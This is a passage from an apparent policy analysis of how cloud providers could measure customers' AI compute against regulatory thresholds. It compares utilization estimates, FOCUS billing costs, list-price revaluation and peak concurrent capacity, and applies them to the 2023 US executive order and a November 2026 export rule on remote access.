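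This favors the developers a regulator most wants to find, since they employ the best engineers. It doesn't give customers a new reason to cheat, because they already want to pay for fewer hours.

The customer also chooses the number format. A provider that reads a tensor activity of 20% on a Rubin chip needs to know whether the numbers were 8 or 16 bits long, and a customer that misreported the format could lower its estimated operation count by a factor of 4.4. The provider could instead always assume the chip's fastest format, but it would then overestimate the operations of every customer who works in 16 bits.

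Declared utilization is the easiest input to abuse. If a provider let customers state their own figure, A could claim 10% instead of 35% and lower its estimate to 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the EU threshold. The claim would be plausible, since many clusters run at 10%. To distinguish training from other work, Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect declarations from customers, compare them with automatic hardware readings and follow up on mismatches. The same procedure would suit utilization. If a cluster drew close to full power for 60 days while supposedly performing a tenth of its peak arithmetic, the provider would have reason to question the customer. The declaration could still be accurate, because jobs limited by memory can produce similar readings.

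If a customer switches off the monitoring, the provider could assume the chips ran at full peak for any hour without readings. C would then have a good reason to leave the monitoring on, because its estimate would otherwise be about eight times too high. The estimate would rise less for a customer that used its chips well. Switching off the monitoring would raise A's estimate from 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which matters if the threshold is between those two numbers but not if it is 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>.

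## Spend

A provider can measure a customer's spend using only its own accounts. It doesn't have to assume how hard the customer's chips worked, as it does when converting hours into operations. A threshold of, say, $50 million a year would be easy to write into a rule, and every provider could apply it.

Spend also covers everything a provider sells. An hour on a Google TPU and an hour on an Nvidia H100 are both priced in dollars, so they can be added without deciding how many of one equal the other. Spend can be measured even for customers who pay per token and have no accelerator-hours.

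Finance departments already check spending figures, and the provider's auditors compare its invoices with its reported revenue. A provider that wanted to hide a large customer from a regulator would have to keep books that didn't match its bank statements.

But the same usage can produce several different amounts of money, and the provider has to choose one.

### One bill, four totals

FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), now in version 1.4, is an open standard for billing data. (FinOps is the industry's term for managing cloud costs.) Cloud companies used to describe their charges only in their own formats, which made bills from two providers hard to compare. Volunteers from cloud companies, software vendors and large customers wrote a common format under the Linux Foundation. It gives four costs for every line of a bill.

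In FOCUS, *List Cost* is the quantity multiplied by the published price before any discount. *Contracted Cost* is the quantity multiplied by the price the customer negotiated, or by the published price if the customer negotiated nothing. *Billed Cost* is what the invoice charges in a billing period. It is the easiest of FOCUS's four costs to audit because billed costs have to add up to the invoice, apart from rounding.

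The fourth amount, effective cost, spreads a prepayment over the usage it pays for (FOCUS, *Effective Cost*). *Learning FOCUS* (micflan, 2024), a series on Microsoft's blog, gives the example of a customer that buys a one-year commitment for $365 on January 1. The billed cost is $365 on that day and zero for the usage that follows, while the effective cost is $1 a day all year.

Suppose customer A's provider lists an H100 at $4.00 an hour. A negotiates this down to $3.00, and a prepaid commitment lowers it to $2.50. A pays the whole amount in December and starts training in January. The table gives A's total for the year it trains.

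| Amount | Price per H100-hour | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| List cost | $4.00 | $92.2 million |
| Contracted cost | $3.00 | $69.1 million |
| Effective cost | $2.50 | $57.6 million |
| Billed cost | Paid the year before | $0 |

All four totals are correct and describe the same 23.0 million accelerator-hours. A is above a $60 million threshold by list or contracted cost and below it by effective or billed cost. Billed cost is the worst choice for a compute threshold because it depends on when A pays. Effective cost at least assigns spending to the period when A used the chips.

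### Credits

A discount lowers the price on the billing line for the chips. A credit appears as a separate line with a negative amount and leaves the charge for the chips unchanged. FOCUS's *Glossary* defines a credit as an incentive or allowance unrelated to the customer's other charges. Cloud companies give credits to startups and research groups, usually hoping they will stay on as paying customers.

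If A had prepaid nothing and the provider had given it $57.6 million in credits, the bill would have one line for 23.0 million hours at $2.50 and another for minus $57.6 million. A would owe nothing, although it had used the same chips for the same 60 days.

Effective cost does not solve this problem. FOCUS requires a credit's effective cost to equal its billed cost, so both totals come to zero. The list-cost total is also wrong if the provider includes credit lines. A credit has no list price, so its billed amount goes in the list-cost column, and A's list total would drop from $92.2 million to $34.6 million.

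The provider can avoid these errors by adding up only the usage lines. FOCUS's *Charge Category* divides lines into usage, purchases, taxes, credits and adjustments, so a single filter can select them. The effective cost of A's usage lines is $57.6 million with or without the credit.

Ordinary credits are too small to change a large customer's tier. At $2.50 an hour, a $1 million credit pays for 400,000 accelerator-hours, less than 2% of A's total. Credits that are part of an investment matter more because they can be far larger.

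Some software companies also use "credits" to mean prepaid units that customers spend on the service. FOCUS classifies these as a virtual currency. They belong in the customer's spend because the customer has paid for them.

### What an H100 has cost

Google charged more than $11 an hour for an H100 in 2023, according to a retrospective by emma (2026), a cloud-management company. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Google's posted price as about $11.06 an hour in July 2026, almost the same as three years earlier.

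Few large customers pay posted prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that companies rent most GPUs through contracts of six months or longer, at prices they negotiate privately. Providers change their posted prices only occasionally, often after contract prices have moved. SemiAnalysis therefore surveys more than 100 providers and buyers each month and publishes an index for one-year H100 contracts. It also arranges some rentals itself and can check its figures against those transactions.

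The index rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many analysts had expected it to fall, since Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same computing more cheaply. But demand for AI agents and generated video used up the spare capacity, and rising memory prices made new servers more expensive. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years before.

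Prices seem to have risen further by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October. The median advertised price across 34 providers that week was $3.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply late in the year, so the market may have turned since then.

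The table applies these prices to A's 23.04 million hours. The cheapest and most expensive offers both come from emma's survey in May 2026.

| Date | Kind of price | Per H100-hour | A's spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google, on demand | $11.00 | $253 million |
| October 2025 | One-year contract index | $1.70 | $39 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract index | $2.35 | $54 million |
| May 2026 | Cheapest offer, interruptible | $1.25 | $29 million |
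| May 2026 | Most expensive offer, Azure on demand | $12.29 | $283 million |
| October 2026 | Index of transactions | $2.74 | $63 million |
| October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 | $81 million |

The extremes differ by a factor of almost ten. A real customer of A's size would probably pay neither, since nobody offers 16,000 linked chips at the cheapest marketplace rate, and a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars would negotiate. The contract index is a fairer guide, and by that measure the cost of A's training run rose 38% in five months.

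The amount of compute that a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to changes with these prices. At October 2025 prices, $50 million bought 29.4 million H100-hours, so A would have been below a $50 million threshold. By March 2026, $50 million bought 21.3 million hours, and A would have been above the threshold. At the October 2026 transaction price, it bought 18.2 million hours. The threshold became more than a third stricter within a year without any regulator deciding to change it. If prices are now falling, the threshold is becoming looser again.

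A regulator could adjust the threshold each month using a published index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines posted prices with contract surveys for the H100, the B200 and the older A100. This would correct for changes in the whole market, but not for when a particular customer signed its contract. For the same chips in the same month, a customer still paying October 2025's contract price spends 28% less than one that signed in March.

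### Discounts and prepayment

FOCUS distinguishes commitment discounts from negotiated discounts, and a customer can have both. The provider publishes the terms of a commitment discount and offers them to anyone who promises a certain amount of use or spending. Negotiated discounts are private, and a customer can have several at once. In micflan's illustrations, negotiation takes 10% off a price and a commitment takes 60% off, so a customer with both would pay 36% of the list price.

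Spend understates the compute of the largest customers because they get discounts. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, in which a single deal can cover roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These companies get good prices partly because their staff can run bare machines without the provider's help, and partly because one large deal spares the provider from finding dozens of smaller customers. A startup that rents 1,000 H100s on demand at $12.29 an hour each spends about as much as a company that rents 5,200 of them at $2.35.

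Spend tends to understate computing power for the customers that frontier-model rules are meant to find. The bias is worst for billed cost and effective cost, which reflect all discounts. Contracted cost reflects negotiated discounts but not commitment discounts.

Prepayment also distorts the timing of billed cost. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies have agreed to pay more than 20% in advance on contracts of over four years, which used to be unusual. If a customer prepaid 25% of a five-year, $1 billion contract, its billed cost would be $250 million in the first month, while a steady month's use would be worth about $17 million. DoiT's *Effective Cost* describes a similar choice at AWS, where a customer can commit for one or three years and pay all, some or none of the price upfront. Effective cost and billed cost have the same total over the commitment but can differ widely in any one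 month.

A provider that warns customers when they approach a threshold would do better to use effective cost, which rises as the customer uses the chips. Billed cost would trigger a false alarm in the first month of the contract and then understate the customer's activity for years.

### Compute in exchange for shares

Some cloud providers also invest in their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC counted more than $20 billion in financial investment across the three, as well as "substantial non-monetary value exchange". According to the FTC, the cloud companies kept rights to equity and a share of revenue, and gained some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.

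How much of this appears on an invoice depends on how the deal is structured. If a provider invests $100 million in cash and the customer spends it all on that provider's chips, the invoices total $100 million. The money has returned to the provider, but the customer's spend is still a fair record of what it used.

If the provider instead hands over $100 million of compute in return for shares, there may be no payment. The provider could send invoices and cancel them with credits, in which case the usage lines would still show prices. It could also treat the compute as its contribution to the partnership and never issue an invoice. The usage would then be recorded only in the system that allocates machines.

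Under a revenue share, only part of the price appears on the compute invoice. For example, a provider could rent out H100s at $1.50 an hour and also take 10% of the customer's sales. On the invoice, the customer would look like an ordinary one with a large discount. If the customer's product became popular, the provider might earn more than the list price, but the extra payments would appear under a different contract. Similarly, a provider that designs its own chips could rent compute cheaply to a customer that agreed to buy those chips for its own data centers.

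Shares can also go from the provider to the customer. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs, announced in March 2025 that it would supply OpenAI with up to $11.9 billion of computing over five years and issue OpenAI $350 million of its own stock as part of the agreement. Treated as a rebate, the stock takes about 3% off the price, and its value changes with CoreWeave's share price. An invoice for servers would list the machines, hours and agreed rates, but not the stock, because the stock is not a charge for computing.

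The 3% error from the CoreWeave deal is harmless, but other deals distort spend more, and the size of the distortion depends on terms that the parties seldom publish in full. A regulator that wanted to use spend would have to require providers to disclose any equity, revenue share or purchase agreement with a customer. Someone would then have to value these terms, which takes judgment, whereas spend was appealing as a measure because the figure was already in the accounts.

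### Bills for other things

Spend can also overstate a customer's compute volume. A bank might pay a provider $60 million a year to run its databases, store its records and host its website, with only $2 million of that going to accelerators. Its total spend would be higher than customer A's at March 2026 prices. But $2 million at $2.74 an hour rents only about 83 H100s for a year, too few to train a frontier model.

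Many cloud customers resemble the bank, so a threshold on total spend would trigger identity and purpose checks on insurers, retailers and television companies. These are often long-established companies that the provider could verify easily. The main harm would be wasted effort for both the provider and the customers.

Cloud bills also include charges beyond the provider's own services. FOCUS has fields for marketplace purchases, such as another company's software bought through the customer's cloud account, and for taxes, which vary by location.

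The provider can exclude most unrelated spending by counting only accelerator products. FOCUS sorts services into broad categories and narrower subcategories, but a category for rented machines would still combine GPU servers with ordinary ones, so the provider has to filter by type of machine. Even then, the price of a GPU server also covers its processors, memory and network connections. According to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), H100s have no universal price because providers package them in different server sizes, regions and service tiers. That probably explains some of the gap between $1.49 an hour for an H100 on the marketplace Vast.ai and $6.98 on Azure.

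Counting only spend on GPU servers also excludes the per-token services that made spend an attractive measure. To include them, the provider would have to keep a list of products that run on accelerators the customer never rents, and update that list as it launches new products.

### Revaluing usage at list price

A provider could remove the effects of discounts, credits and payment dates by valuing all of a customer's usage at list price. Finout's *List Cost*, the documentation of a cost-management product, describes how the company already gets list prices from billing fields at AWS, Google and Azure, so that its users can see their costs without promotions or commitments.

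For a customer that rents only one type of chip, the result is the number of accelerator-hours multiplied by a constant. With several types, the provider adds up hours × price for each one:

List-price total = (H100-hours × H100 price) + (B200-hours × B200 price) + ...

Dividing total spend by the H100 price gives H100-hours, with every other chip weighted by its price relative to an H100. AWS's prepaid prices in 2026 were $5.97 an hour for an H100 and $10.58 for a B200 in a rack, so a B200 counts as 1.77 H100s. The table compares these price weights with weights based on total processing performance (TPP), under which a B200 counts as 2.27 H100s.

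| Customer | Value at AWS's prepaid prices | In H100-hours, weighted by price | In H100-hours, weighted by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $138 million | 23.0 million | 23.0 million |
| B | $105 million | 17.5 million | 17.5 million |
| C | $209 million | 35.0 million | 35.0 million |
| D | $107 million | 17.9 million | 22.9 million |
| E | $69 million | 11.5 million | 11.5 million |

After revaluation, A's total no longer depends on its discounts, credits or date of payment. Revalued spend is very close to a count of weighted accelerator-hours, except for D, because AWS charges less for a B200 than its arithmetic speed would imply. Without weights, D would have 10.1 million hours, so prices correct for about 60% of the difference in speed between the two chips.

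Prices are less stable than performance scores. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) compiled posted prices from 52 providers and found that prices for the newest chips, including the B200, had roughly doubled in a year, while the H100's stayed within a narrow range. The B200's price-based weight relative to the H100 would therefore have roughly doubled too, and D would have looked about twice as large at the end of that year as at the start, even if it used the same chips for the same time. The doubling reflects a shortage of B200s. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s that AWS could take back, more than AWS later charged for prepaid chips that it could not.

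The regulator would also have to specify whose list price to use. Sarı found that the big cloud companies list the same GPU at three to six times the price of the cheapest specialists. If each provider used its own list, a customer could cut its measured spend by that factor by moving from a big cloud company to one of those specialists. Some usage has no list price. AWS warns that the list price column in its FOCUS-format export may be empty for certain products, and a provider that builds a cluster to order for an AI company may never publish a price for it.

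A single price table, fixed by the regulator for all providers, would solve these problems, but its prices would only serve as performance weights, and TPP gives better weights with less work. Revaluation is more useful for per-token services, where there are no chips to count. If B bought tokens, the provider could value them at the published price and get a figure that did not depend on how it divided its idle capacity among customers. That figure would include any profit the provider makes on the model, so it would still be hard to compare with a figure for rented chips.

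### What the customer controls

Spend is easier to manipulate than accelerator-hours, because a customer can change how it pays for a training run without slowing the run down, as splitting it between clusters would. The customer may also distort the figure unintentionally, because every legitimate way of saving money lowers it.

The customer can choose when to pay, by prepaying or paying in arrears, and can sign a long contract when prices are low. Effective cost corrects for the payment date but not the signing date. Currency adds a smaller error for customers outside the United States. FOCUS gives costs in the invoice currency, so the provider has to convert them before comparing them with a dollar threshold, and the result depends on the exchange rate. According to micflan, Microsoft updates its rates twice a year. A provider that uses a daily rate could get a different total for the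 same usage.

The customer can also choose who pays. A parent company, an investor or a university might receive the bill for a project that somebody else runs. In FOCUS, a billing account receives the invoice and can have many sub-accounts that use the machines, so the provider would need to total spend by the real user of each sub-account. When another company sends the invoice, the provider's own data may contain no billed cost, because FOCUS prevents double counting by requiring a company that is not responsible for invoicing a charge to record its billed cost as zero.

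Reselling compute is common in the largest deals. SemiAnalysis describes big cloud companies that rent a cluster from a smaller specialist and pass it on to an AI company, because lenders trust the big company to pay. The specialist's invoices list the big company as the customer, and the AI company's name appears only on the big company's invoices. The spend at each step includes a different profit margin, so the two totals would not match even if a regulator could trace both to the same chips.

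The form of payment is the hardest to check. A provider can find credits in its billing system and disregard them when calculating spend. Other departments usually handle shares and revenue agreements, and a reseller further down the chain may not know about them. The provider's usage lines still record the number of machines and hours for everything it invoiced, including compute it gave away through credits.

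## Peak concurrent capacity

The other three units add up what a customer has rented, computed or paid for over time. Peak concurrent capacity is a speed. To find it, a provider multiplies the number of accelerators a customer holds at one moment by the performance of each, and takes the highest result in the period:

Peak capacity = highest value of (accelerators held × performance per accelerator)

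If the customer holds several types of chip, the provider multiplies the number of each type by its performance per chip and adds the results. It can state the total in operations per second or in total processing performance (TPP), an export-control score that also accounts for the numbers' bit length. Customer A's 16,000 H100s have a peak performance of 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> 16-bit operations per second, or about 253 million TPP.

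The US government set one threshold for AI computing in this unit in October 2023 and another, about 130 times lower, in November 2026.

### Settling the definition

A provider can easily find a customer's peak from its allocation log, which shows when each machine started and stopped, but it has to combine the customer's accounts first. If one account runs 5,000 chips by day and another runs 5,000 by night, their separate peaks add up to 10,000, although the customer never holds more than 5,000. Hourly bills can also inflate the peak. A customer that returns 1,000 chips at 10:20 and starts 1,000 others at 10:30 is counted as having 2,000 in the 10 o'clock hour.

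A rule also needs a minimum duration for a peak. Without one, a script that accidentally starts ten times too many machines for five minutes could move a customer into the top tier. A minimum of seven days would exclude such accidents at little risk, because a customer whose chips run at 35% of their 16-bit peak would need about 48,000 H100s to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a week, and ten times as many for 10<sup>26</sup>. But a customer could avoid being counted by releasing some chips every sixth day.

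Network companies solved this problem long ago for customers whose traffic comes in bursts. Many of them measure traffic every five minutes, ignore the highest 5% of the month's readings (36 hours in a 30-day month) and charge based on the highest remaining reading. Applied to chips, this method would ignore a spike of a few hours but still count all of a large cluster that a customer held six days out of seven.

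Customer C's peak is 4,000 H100s whether the measure counts reserved or running chips, because all 4,000 run at once for a third of the time. Counting idle time tripled its accelerator-hours but doesn't change its peak. The choice between reserved and running chips matters for a customer that reserves 4,000 and never runs more than 1,000. A rule that limits access should count all 4,000, because the customer could start the rest within minutes. It should leave out quotas, the maximum a provider allows a customer to rent on demand, since the provider may not have that many chips free.

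The hardest choice is whether the chips must share a fast network. That depends on why a regulator would care about capacity at all.

### Why training needs capacity

A frontier developer has to finish training within months, because a model that took three years to train would compete with models that rivals had started later, with faster chips and better methods. Published runs are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3's main training run used 2.66 million accelerator-hours on 2,048 chips, which is 54 days. Meta's 30.8 million accelerator-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would take 80 days on 16,000 chips, and longer if Meta used fewer chips for part of the run.

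A deadline converts an amount of arithmetic into a number of chips. The table assumes H100s that average 35% of their 16-bit peak.

| Time allowed | H100s for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | H100s for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11,100 | 111,000 |
| 90 days | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 180 days | 1,900 | 18,600 |
| 365 days | 920 | 9,200 |

A customer's peak capacity is at least as high as its average, so a customer that uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model on H100s in half a year must at some point hold at least about 18,600 of them, unless its software is much more efficient than usual.

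The chips must also exchange data quickly. In the standard method, groups of chips work on different examples and combine their results after every step, so that every copy of the model gets the same update. A step typically takes seconds. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one update in 16-bit numbers is 140 GB. A single link of 100 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centers, needs 11 seconds to carry it, and a 1-gigabit connection needs 19 minutes. Large clusters divide the traffic among thousands of faster links, but chips at a hundred scattered sites would spend most of their time waiting for data.

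The premise about time is convincing for a company with competitors, but weaker for a government laboratory that can wait. The premise about networks has weakened as developers have learned to train with less communication.

The size of the model is uncertain too. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days needs about 11,000 H100s, so a regulator that set its capacity threshold by assuming a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss this run.

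### A ceiling on operations

Capacity limits how much a customer can compute:

Operations ≤ peak capacity × time × utilization

At 35% utilization, A's cluster would need about 210 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. B's cluster is an eighth of the size, so it would take eight times as long, or more than four and a half years. The last column gives the shortest possible time, which assumes every chip runs at its 16-bit peak throughout.

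| Customer | Operations per second | TPP | Days to 10<sup>26</sup> at 35% | Days at full peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 253 million | 209 | 73 |
| B | 2.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 32 million | 1,670 | 585 |
| C | 4.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 63 million | 836 | 293 |
| D | 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 252 million | 210 | 73 |
| E | 7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 127 million | 418 | 146 |

Only C holds its chips for longer than the time in the last column, so an estimate of operations at full peak and a capacity check clear the same four customers. But the provider can do the capacity check months earlier. It can clear A on the day A signs, and would need to check again only if A asked for an extension.

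Measuring peak concurrent capacity avoids the main weakness of Egan and Heim's running total, which might cross a threshold only when a training run is nearly over. The provider knows a customer's capacity as soon as it allocates the chips, even if the customer rents on demand and has not said how long it will keep them.

A regulator can also use the formula in reverse to choose a threshold. A customer needs roughly 5,300 H100s to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a year at 60% utilization, which is about the best that developers report. If a customer's peak stayed below that number, a regulator could be fairly confident that the customer was not using this provider's chips alone to train a model with that much compute in a year.

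### The 2023 threshold and its revision

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. Until the Commerce Department settled on a definition, the order covered machines in a single data center linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines without a direct link still belonged to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joined them.

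That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. The order did not specify a number format, and at the 8-bit peak about 50,500 would reach it.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, which never took effect, to make the reports quarterly. The rule would have kept the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second but not counted the advertised speedup from sparsity toward it. It would also have raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have left out many ordinary data centers, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center.

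The threshold was high even for frontier training. At 35% utilization, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 33 days, while 37,000 H100s could do so in 90 days without qualifying as a large cluster. The order partly closed this gap by separately requiring developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The duty to report a cluster fell on whoever acquired, built or possessed it. A cloud company with 150,000 linked H100s would have had to report them even if it rented them to a thousand small customers. To sort customers into tiers, a provider would have to apply the threshold to each customer's share.

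### The November 2026 threshold

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export controls did not cover renting computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The Bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014.

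Wiley reads the November 2026 rule as narrowing that position. The rule controls chips based on how a data center will use them. A seller needs a license if it knows the data center will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China or the other places on the rule's list. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a license before it gives such companies access above the threshold, even if it took no part in the original export.

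Capacity suits a rule that applies to exporters, because an exporter can add up the total processing performance (TPP) of a shipment from its packing list but cannot know how many hours the data center's customers will rent.

The table shows how many chips of each type reach the two US thresholds.

| Chip | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 16-bit | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 8-bit | 12 million TPP |
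|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 333 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, so one rack is below the November threshold and two exceed it. At October 2026 prices, renting 760 H100s cost about $18 million a year, which a medium-sized company could afford.

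The thresholds differ so much because they serve different purposes. The 2023 order was meant to collect information about the few US clusters that might train the next generation of models. The November rule is meant to deny compute to particular companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the target as a level of computing power that "can be used for training or running" advanced models. Those companies already need a license to buy even one of the controlled chips. The 12 million TPP threshold therefore works as an allowance for small-scale renting and has little to do with the scale of frontier AI.

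The allowance is still useful to a Chinese developer. 760 chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about 146 days if slower communication or a shortage of memory did not delay them. They equal about 42% of the capacity DeepSeek used on average to serve all its users on a day in February 2025. At 35% utilization, they would perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, slightly less than the European Union's threshold for a single model, and would need about 12 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

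The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a larger allowance than the November threshold, but it applied to shipments. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a company outside the embargoed countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP of chips, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a license. A recipient could therefore have built up about 5,100 H100s over three years. The November threshold applies to access, so it doesn't grow with time.

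### How to count to 12 million

The rule counts the capacity a customer can use, whether or not the customer uses it. TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance and does not account for hours or utilization, and the Bureau refers to data centers that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power. Customer C would still count at 63 million TPP even in the months when its chips sat idle.

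Shared capacity is harder to count. A data center might run 5,000 H100s as a single pool and sell a Chinese company a tenth of the pool's time. The company's share would be 500 H100s, which is below the threshold, but its jobs might run on any of the 5,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider serving these customers from separate compute, which would at least make the count clear.

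It is also uncertain whether a data center has to add its Chinese customers together. The Bureau's introduction to the rule refers to access provided "to or for an entity", but its summary refers to compute supplied to "companies". The law firms also differ, with Wiley using the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural. Ten unrelated Chinese startups with 100 H100s each would have 15.8 million TPP in total, so the data center would need a license if it had to add them together. Counted separately, each startup would have 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold.

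Morrison Foerster describes a threshold on access at a data center, which fits a sum over all customers better than a separate allowance for each, though "aggregate" could simply mean that the data center adds up its chips. Given the possible penalties, a cautious operator would count all customers together until the Bureau says otherwise.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlike the 2023 order, this description gives no minimum network speed. Cloud companies routinely copy data and shift work between regions, so an operator's data centers could count as linked even if the network between them couldn't support a joint training run. If a Chinese company rented 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Japan from such an operator,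 it would have 12.7 million TPP and the operator would need a license. If the sites were not linked, they would be counted separately, at 6.3 million each.

A company could therefore avoid the limit by spreading its chips across unlinked sites. With 700 H100s in each of ten such data centers, it would have 7,000 in total without exceeding 12 million TPP at any of them. It could not easily train one model on all 7,000, but it could run a finished model at every site, using almost four times as many chips as DeepSeek's service used in February 2025. This is a considerable weakness in a rule that is partly about running models, although officials could still treat the arrangement as evasion.

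Different chips with the same total TPP can do different amounts of useful work. At the threshold, H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, while Rubins have 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, because Rubin's high TPP comes from 8-bit arithmetic. A customer that wanted the most 16-bit training capacity under the limit would choose the H100. For inference, it might prefer the H200 because of its faster memory.

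### Reactions from industry

Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and calls some of the rule's statements about past deals "contestable". The rule makes claims about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before November, when the Bureau's old opinions seemed to allow it. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. After that, those without one face future export restrictions.

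Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). The rule's origin also drew criticism. The Bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

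AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that by early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. A customer at the threshold would pay $18 million a year, so most of that business probably came from customers far above it, and doubling the threshold would not have saved many of the deals. SemiAnalysis also suggested that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas. If so, how the rule treats separate sites will matter more than the size of the threshold.

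### Four awkward cases

A film studio might rent 16,000 H100s for a single day to finish rendering a scene. Its peak would equal A's, but it would use only 384,000 accelerator-hours, a sixtieth of A's total. It would pay about $1 million at October prices. If it secretly trained a model instead, it could perform only about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations that day. A provider that ignored the highest 5% of readings in each month would not count this burst.

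Large inference services are harder to separate from training. B uses its 2,000 H100s only for inference, but they have as much capacity as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Many services also need more chips at busy times. A service that used 3,000 chips for half the day and 1,000 for the other half would average 2,000, so its peak capacity would overstate its average use by 50%.

A network condition helps only partly here. An inference service consists of many independent copies of a model, and each copy needs only a few servers, so the copies can run anywhere. But providers often put them in the same well-connected clusters they rent out for training, so two customers doing the same work could get very different scores depending on where the provider had free chips.

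Reinforcement learning weakens the condition further. The model learns from scores on its own answers, and producing those answers is inference, which can take much of the compute. The chips that produce them send back small amounts of text and occasionally receive an updated copy of the model. Sending a model with 671 billion 8-bit parameters over one link of 100 gigabits per second takes 54 seconds.

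A developer could adjust a model on 4,000 linked H100s and produce answers on another 12,000 spread over six other sites. All 16,000 would be working on the same model, but the largest cluster under the 2023 definition would contain 4,000.

Some developers also split the communication-intensive part of training among sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. That year, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. This cuts traffic between groups by a factor of roughly hundreds, though the researchers showed it on models far smaller than those at the frontier. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have been below the 2023 threshold. Under the 2024 proposal, they could have counted as one cluster of 120,000 if the connection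 between them was fast enough.

To sort customers into tiers, a provider would do better to count the total number of chips a customer holds across all locations. This count will include some inference services that a network condition would exclude. But frontier developers use many clusters at once for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, so the provider can identify them from the total even when no single cluster stands out. The provider can record the size of the largest linked cluster separately to help judge whether one large conventional training run is possible.

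### Smaller clusters for longer

A customer can lower its peak by renting fewer chips for longer. Customer A could do the same training on 8,000 H100s in 120 days or on 4,000 in 240 days. Both options use about 23.0 million accelerator-hours, so it would pay about the same. Its software might run slightly more efficiently on 4,000 chips because fewer chips have to wait for each other.

For a frontier developer, a delay of 180 days could mean releasing a model after a competitor has released a better one, so few would accept it merely to avoid an identity check. A company that expected to fail the check, or that could not get a license, would have more reason to wait. But at the November threshold, A's training run would take about three and a half years on 760 H100s.

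A customer could also rent from several providers, and each would see only its own part of the peak, as with E's 8,000 chips. Alternating between accounts at one provider wouldn't help much. A customer that used 4,000 chips in one account for a month and 4,000 in another the next month would halve its peak compared with using both accounts at once, but it would also halve its speed.

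## Training and inference shares

All four units count training and inference the same way. Customer A used 23.0 million accelerator-hours to train a model, and customer B used 17.5 million to serve a finished one. A threshold of 15 million H100-hours would put both in the top tier but leave out customer E, whose 11.5 million hours at this provider were half of a training project as large as A's. If the provider could separate training from inference, it could exclude B from the top tier and lower the threshold enough to include E.

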